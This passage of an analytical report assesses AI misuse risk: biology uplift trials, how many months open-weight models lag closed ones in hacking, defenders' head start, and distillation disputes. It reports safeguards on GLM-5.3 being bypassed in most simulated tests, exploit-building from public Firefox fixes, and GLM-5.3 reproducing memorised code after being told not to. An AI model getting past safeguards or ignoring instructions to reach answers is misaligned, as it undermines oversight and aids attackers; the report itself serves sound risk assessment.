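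The laboratory trial supports this view. Over 90% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

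OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information people could find online without AI, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back. The rarity of biological attacks is consistent with this. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. The typical biological attack killed nobody. The historical record is limited evidence, however, because it may reflect how few people want to use such weapons, and almost all of it predates capable language models.

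Trial results give good reason to doubt the argument from tacit knowledge. Novices were expected to struggle to learn to grow cells without a teacher, yet 55% of those with only the internet managed it. In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory tasks. Those with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well. A trial in which nearly everyone succeeds can't show much uplift, so the pilot is weak evidence about what models add. But it suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier for simple procedures than people assume.

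The second reply is that models can increasingly replace an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below expert level to well above it on a test of troubleshooting in virology. A novice can show a model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what happened, which isn't possible with a textbook. Yet 40% of the people with models in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images did not do better at growing cells, so using this feature more might not have changed the result.

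Some failures in the trial came from the models' errors rather than participants' lack of manual skill. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct ones no more often. Better models could fix these errors, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of them.

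A lack of hands-on skill probably limits novices a good deal, and it explains why strong test scores have not led to strong laboratory results. But some of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of good advice, and that problem could shrink as models improve.

### What the trials imply for open models

None of these trials reports a result for a named open-weight model. The laboratory trial is still relevant to open models because they have since matched the hosted models of mid-2025 on general measures of ability. In the hacking tests described earlier, for example, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any Claude model in the trial. An open model this capable would probably help a novice about as much as the trial's models helped its participants, which was modestly in the laboratory and considerably more with planning and computer work.

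This inference assumes that models with similar general ability are equally good at biology. An open model may be worse at biology if its developer filtered biological material out of the training data, and worse at troubleshooting if it handles images poorly. Smaller open models are unlikely to help more than the hosted models in the trial did, so the trial's results are better read as a rough upper limit on how much smaller models help. The results are some evidence that a model small enough to run on a laptop would not get most novices through the laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about planning, where even modest models might add something to a web search.

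The trial provides much less evidence about trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill that novices lack. They can also recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so they might get more from the same model. OpenAI's study included experts but tested only their written answers, and none of the trials compared trained scientists' laboratory work with and without AI.

There also seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026, whether open or hosted. The newest models could have passed a threshold that those of mid-2025 had not reached, and the existing trials could not have detected this. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning novices to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and an open model whose safeguards have been removed, and one with the internet and the newest hosted model. Comparing the first two groups would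 show what open models already add, and comparing the last two would show how much safeguards on the newest model could still prevent. If completion rates were as low as in the 2026 trial, the study would need at least 750 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling between the first two groups. OpenAI points out that each such study teaches more people about dangerous biology, which is a reason to limit the number of participants.

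## How long a defended model stays ahead of open ones

Safeguards on a new model can keep a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. For hacking, the best open models of 2026 took roughly four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, and models that run on a home computer take longer. A few months is long enough to put some defences in place, such as faster browser updates, but far too short for others.

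### Two windows

The window defined earlier ends when any open-weight model matches the defended one. A second, longer window ends when an open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware, such as a single gaming graphics card, reaches the same level. The difference can be large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the listed minimum for running Kimi K3 in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, is eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre GPUs. An attacker who rents such hardware leaves a payment trail and can lose access, but an attacker who can run the model on a home computer doesn't need a supplier.

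### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the lead is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, then subtract the release dates. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months therefore measure a lead that has already ended, and can't be used to determine when an open model will reach 60.

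Epoch AI applied a more careful version of this method to its own index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

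The average lag depends on how Epoch AI defined "significantly". Scores on the index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

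Several things can make the measured lag between open and closed models too short. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, since these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a related problem from the security company Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers it hadn't worked out. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public scores suggest.

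Weak elicitation can make it too long. Testers who make little effort to get the best out of an open model will underrate it. Even the allowance of tokens has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured task length by how long an expert would need. With 2 million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing a task of 3.1 hours. With 10 million, this rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about as much as ten months of progress:

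log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings

1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

Lyptus estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months. Testing the two kinds of model with different token limits could easily hide a lag of that size or make it look twice as long.

### AISI's comparison of hacking ability

AISI published its first analysis of the lag in July 2026, using the short tasks and the simulated networks described earlier. It chose 70 short tasks from its full set of 96 because it had results on them for older models. The tasks cover four levels of difficulty:

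| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | a technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released roughly four months earlier, at all four levels. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. However, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than eight months older than V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's lag may be slightly longer than five months.

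The lag was longer on The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro failed to match Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind than that on The Last Ones.

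AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shortened, though the 2026 figure is based on only two open models. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Price shortens the lag in practice. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI compared the cost per task at the developers' list prices:

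| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

One task with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 45 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can spend the savings on retries, so comparing the models at the same number of attempts overstates how far behind the open model is.

The price difference has persisted with newer models. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian site The Geek, describes tests by the company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

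### Why the estimates differ

Two estimates of how far GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, trails the frontier show how much the result depends on the method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put it around four months behind the leading US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from November 2026, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

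| Source | What it measures | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability, 2023 to October 2025 | best on each day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, January to May 2026 | best on each day | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | general ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | length of general tasks, September 2026 | trend across models | 4.4 months |
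| Lyptus, in The Decoder | length of hacking tasks | open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| AISI | short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| US government, in The Straits Times | hacking, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry | hacking, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the longer lags in the table are for hacking. One likely reason is that general indexes rely heavily on well-known public tests, where open models do best. Closed models also made especially large gains in hacking during 2026. The history of the lag also differs meaningfully between two general indexes, Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's, according to the forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier*.

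The lag also varies between skills within a single model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, which nobody had independently verified at the time. On a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. By these figures, Mythos 5 had already lost its lead in finding flaws but still led in building exploits.

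Mozilla's analysis suggests that the lag will keep shrinking. It estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because trends fitted to a few recent releases are fragile, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Some open developers also train on the outputs of closed models (distillation), which helps them catch up with a stronger model much more than it helps them pass it.

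### The lag on a home computer

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, used four measures of general ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the lag as "within a year". Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests.

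Newer figures suggest that small models still trail by a lot. In Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below. A model that fits on one GPU may still need a data-centre chip. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Inkling-Small, an open model that fits on a single Nvidia B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what an RTX 5090 has. Mozilla measured the gap in points, so its figures don't directly update Epoch AI's estimate, which is in months.

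Neither figure covers hacking specifically. The small open models in AISLE's tests could spot some serious flaws, but AISLE didn't ask them to build exploits. Some evidence suggests that exploit-building is spreading beyond the largest models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. A smaller version of a very large model won't necessarily fit on a gaming card, so this doesn't mean that the second window has ended.

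### How much ability a lag represents

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in ability if we know how fast ability is growing. Suppose the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a little faster than Lyptus found. The ratio between closed and open models is then:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

4 months: 2^(4 / 4.7) ≈ 1.8

7 months: 2^(7 / 4.7) ≈ 2.8

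If the best closed model could complete ten-hour tasks, the best open one would manage tasks of about 3.6 to 5.5 hours. The same lag produces a larger gap when progress is faster. If the doubling time halved, the best closed model could complete tasks about 3.3 to 7.9 times as long as the best open one could, and defenders with closed models would be much further ahead even though their head start lasted no longer.

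In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first closed model to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3 became the first open model to do so in July, so by that measure closed models stayed ahead for only about three months. But K3 finished far less often than the best hosted models of the time, so in July it could replace them only for attackers who could tolerate many failures.

A first success also depends partly on luck. A model with a 5% chance of finishing each run has about a 40% chance of finishing at least one of ten:

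1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Testers could easily miss such a model's ability and conclude that the window ended later than it did. Average progress over many runs is a steadier measure, but it can hide the rare success that an attacker needs.

### What defenders can do with the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't keep a capability from spreading for long and should use the buffer to prepare for its arrival.

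Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why such buffers keep appearing in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given level, so more developers can afford to do it (the access effect). They also let the developers with the most computing power train even better models (the performance effect). Each capability spreads, but the biggest developers usually have a newer one by then. This lead helps defenders if a stronger model can counter attacks by a weaker one. It doesn't help much against a harm like fake sexual imagery, because a better model can't undo what the older one did.

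Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use the buffer before open models caught up by giving only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also notes a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos. Defenders evidently used their head start, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

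How much a head start is worth depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders begin work when the closed model appears and need *A* months, and the window lasts *W* months, attackers with open models have:

exposure = A − W (or zero, if W is longer)

If a defended model stays six months ahead of open ones, a defence that takes six months will be ready by the time they catch up. A defence that takes five years would still leave 54 months of exposure, compared with 60 without the lead.

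### Browser updates and hospital equipment

Faster browser updates are a defence that can be put in place within six months. When the makers of an open-source browser fix a flaw, the fix often appears in their public code before users receive it. Attackers can read the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this to Firefox, using only information that was public when each version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer.

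The experiment took considerable preparation, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Ament and colleagues reported it. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

Browser makers can respond quickly because they control the update process and most users get updates automatically. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but that is still too slow against an attack that takes less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend further steps, such as keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship. Like weekly updates, these steps are mostly changes to how developers work, and none of them requires new technology or a new law.

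A hospital can't adapt at that speed. It may have scanners and infusion pumps that it expects to use for ten years or more, and whose software only the manufacturer can update. Replacing them takes money and planning, and staff can't switch them off while patients need them. Within six months a hospital could perhaps list its vulnerable machines, disconnect some from the internet and check that its backups work, which would help but wouldn't fix the flaws.

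The head start may even make things worse for organisations that are slow to install updates. Every fix that defenders publish gives attackers information about a flaw, and attackers can now use open models to turn it into an exploit cheaply. Publishing fixes is still the right policy, because someone might have discovered the flaw anyway, but it mainly benefits people who install updates quickly.

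### Whether the window is too short to matter

GLM-5.3 seems to strengthen the case that the window before open models catch up is too short. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In July 2026 Drew Dennison, a co-founder of Semgrep, told the outlet that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at building exploits. GLM-5.3 arrived the following month and nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and sooner than people planning for the window had expected.

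Safeguards on the open model did little to extend the defended model's lead. Z.ai planned to use the two-week delay before GLM-5.3's release to strengthen the model's safeguards, and to limit its most sensitive functions to verified users. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that all failed on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM-5.3.

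Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more optimistic about defence. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue is right about defences like browser updates, which protect everyone who receives them, while Papadatos is right about hospitals, which each have to secure their own equipment.

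Even a short lead can prevent harm, and each new capability creates another. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The tests differed, but closed models evidently still had abilities that open ones lacked. Defenders with access to closed models may be able to stay a few months ahead indefinitely. Many don't have access, because developers restrict the strongest models to chosen partners. Z.ai cited this restriction as a reason to release GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source projects need such tools too. Giving more defenders access as soon as a closed model is ready would make a short lead more useful without slowing research.

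The reply is weaker for biology, where some defences, such as new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, can take years. AISI warns against applying its results beyond hacking, so we can't use the lag of four to seven months in hacking to infer how long a biological window would last.

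## Distillation: passing frontier abilities to smaller open models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common and mostly legitimate way to make a small, cheap model, but it also helps open models catch up with models that have safeguards against misuse. Distillation passes on ways of reasoning much more easily than facts, so it probably matters more for hacking than for misuses that depend on rare knowledge.

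### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they train on its answers the student. The process usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, often writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away bad answers, for example by checking a final number or running the code.
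4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely.

Step 3 lets the student learn from answers that are better than the teacher's average. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one correct solution 97% of the time.

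An older form of distillation matches the teacher's probabilities instead of copying its text. Suppose the teacher is choosing the next word and gives "so" a probability of 70%, "therefore" 25% and "hence" 5%. A student that copies text sees only the word the teacher wrote. A student that matches probabilities sees all three numbers. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a word, *q* is the student's and *w* is the word the teacher wrote, the student tries to minimise:

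copying text: −log q(w)

matching probabilities: −Σ p(v) log q(v), added up over every possible word *v*

If the teacher picks words according to its own probabilities, copying its text teaches a student model the same thing, on average, as matching those probabilities directly. Text is a noisier signal, but a developer can make up for the noise by training on more of the teacher's answers. This matters because customers of a hosted model usually see only its text, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read all its probabilities.

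### DeepSeek-R1's six students

The best-documented case is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained on its answers. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the company made the smaller models. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also removed answers that were hard to read or mixed languages, then added about 200,000 samples of general material such as writing and translation.

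The final set had 804,745 samples, three-quarters of them maths or code. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in the initial training of R1's base model. Creating them took about 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek valued at $10,000. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on two or three passes through the set.

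| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
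| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o easily at competition maths and narrowly at programming, although it takes up only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It was built on a Llama model that Meta had released six months earlier. People can therefore add abilities to an open model after its release, and tests of the original version can miss them.

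DeepSeek did not report how the six models scored before distillation. As a rough comparison for the 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier maths model of the same size, scored 7.9% on AIME 2024. The student scored 55.5% after distillation, though part of the gap comes from its newer base model.

For a cleaner comparison at 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek trained the same Qwen base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and earns a reward for correct answers. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. In other experiments on a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on this test. It did improve the earlier Qwen maths model's score, but only to 22.3%. Small models seem to learn long reasoning much more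 easily from examples than by trial and error.

The models distilled from R1 are now old. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey from August, still covers them, but comparable recent scores for small distilled models are hard to find. Small open models as a group still trail the leading models by a wide margin, according to the Mozilla figures given earlier.

High maths scores did not make the students good at hacking either. In Forescout's 2025 tests, one of the two models that found no flaws was distilled from R1. R1's training set may partly explain this, because most samples were a single question and answer, while a long attack requires a model to use tools and respond to what happens. R1 itself could not use tools such as search engines.

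### Why reasoning passes more easily than facts

A reasoning model breaks a problem into steps, checks its work and tries again after a mistake. Nearly every maths or code sample from R1 showed some of these habits, so the student models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of them. A particular chemistry fact might appear in one sample or none.

The scores fit this explanation. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition maths, but on the science questions, which require knowledge as well as reasoning, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. However, only about 1% of the training samples were on science, so the student may also have lacked practice at that kind of question.

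Reasoning training also adds few facts when the model's size stays the same. DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base model. On AIME, a math competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. OpenAI's o1-mini had a wider gap between reasoning and factual recall, scoring 63.6% on AIME but 7.0% on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scored 38.2%.

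### How much an 8-billion-parameter model could know

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, then checked what the models had learned. Because they had drawn the details at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth city chosen from 200 equally likely options carries log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. A whole biography, with a name, birth date, city, university, degree subject and employer, carries roughly 50 bits.

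Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that gives:

8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

This would be enough for about 300 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a small model could in principle hold the lot. "In principle" is important, because the models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. Other conditions reduced the amount:

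| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven times as much junk text | about 0.05 | 0.05 GB |

The last row is closest to how uncommon facts appear in a model's web training data. The second row matters because people often compress models to run them at home. Labelling the useful text with its source recovered most of the loss caused by junk text.

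*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let an 8-billion-parameter model store 3.6 gigabytes. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. By that estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold less than 1% of those facts. The 2-bit figure comes from tidy, artificial facts, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

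These results also suggest why distillation is a poor way to pass on facts. R1's student models were trained on each sample two or three times, so a fact that appeared in one sample came up only two or three times in training, not 100 or 1,000. A developer could repeat each fact in many samples, but would first have to know which facts the student model needed.

### Misuses that need rare knowledge

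A small model can know a particular dangerous fact even though its total knowledge is limited. English text averages about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, based on Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. At that rate, a specialised textbook of 200,000 words would contain about 140,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold. Whether the model has learned that material depends much more on its training data than on its size, which is why filtering the data can work when refusal training doesn't.

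The limit matters more for misuse that needs many uncommon facts from different places, such as troubleshooting a laboratory experiment, where any of hundreds of obscure details could have caused the failure. A small distilled model might reason well about the problem but lack the one detail that explains it, and then confidently give a wrong answer that a novice can't recognise as wrong. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, so a large open model is a more likely substitute here.

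A search engine makes up for part of the small model's missing knowledge, because a model can reason about a document it has never memorised. The small model's disadvantage is then greatest for knowledge that is hard to find or unwritten, which a larger model may not have learned either. Hacking depends less on memory, because software makers publish many flaws and the code is often available to read. The hard part is working out what to do with that information, so distilled reasoning is more useful here, provided the student model also learns to use tools.

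### Anthropic's accusations

By 2026, developers were allegedly seeking that skill from their teacher models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
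| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, tool use |

These numbers are large enough to matter if each exchange is comparable to one of the samples used to train R1's student models. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the number of those samples, while MiniMax's is about 16 times as large as the number of samples. But the comparison is loose, because an exchange with a coding agent may be only one step of a longer task.

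Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include it, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The accusation drew little public sympathy, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that people found it ironic for Anthropic to complain about distillation after training its own models on copyrighted work. That is a fair point about ownership, but it doesn't affect whether the abilities passed from one model to another.

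When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, a competitor can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is public. Anthropic says it now looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, shares information with other companies and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Bans alone are unlikely to be enough, since one reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

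### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. He did not object to ordinary distillation for making smaller models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets the administration's comments as support for open models combined with a tougher stance towards China.

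Many researchers were unconvinced, mainly because Kratsios had published no evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Braden Hancock, co-founder of Snorkel AI, also thought it almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable that quickly. The German broadcaster DW quotes Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, who credits K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. Beijing has called such accusations baseless.

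The dates are good evidence that Fable 5 was not the main source of K3's abilities. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs, which would take far less time than training a model from scratch. Test scores for Fable 5 were published in June, so some people could evidently use it before 1 July. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

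Some evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude's text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to the Russian outlet The Insider (2026). However, K3 could have picked up this habit from the web. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. Greenblatt's result also can't show how much Claude's text improved K3.

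In *On Kimi K3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, and that the model's unusual size explains many. He adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index falls exactly on the trend for Chinese models. This is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable, but weaker evidence against distillation in general, because if earlier Chinese models also learned from American ones, the trend already includes the benefit.

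### Whether a teacher's refusals limit the student

K3 did well on general tests but reached less than a third of the milestones on ExploitBench, while the leading US models reached about three-quarters. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the contrast. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit-writing. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so those models could use abilities that someone distilling from the public service could hardly have reached.

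If this is right, safeguards on hosted models have a benefit that the argument about substitutes leaves out. A refusal would deny help to the person asking and also keep the answer out of the next open model's training data. The idea is plausible and fits DeepSeek's findings on reasoning, where student models became good at what their training samples demonstrated.

But K3's results have several other possible explanations. Open models often do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. Both Mowshowitz and Semafor judged K3 weaker in use than its benchmarks implied, so it might have disappointed on any new and difficult test. CAISI's charts also show Chinese models behind US ones in hacking since early 2025, and the best US models had just made unusually large gains. Moonshot may also have done less training on exploits, which can matter a lot. DeepSeek, for example, applied little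 reinforcement learning to software engineering when it trained R1, and R1 beat V3 by only 7 points on a software engineering test but by 41 on AIME.

K3's result on the simulated network attack also fits the theory poorly. Anthropic's classifiers should block that kind of work too, yet K3 completed the whole attack once. A better test would compare K3 with US models on equally new and difficult problems in subjects Claude refuses and subjects it doesn't. If K3 trailed much further behind in the refused subjects, the teacher's refusals would be a likely cause.

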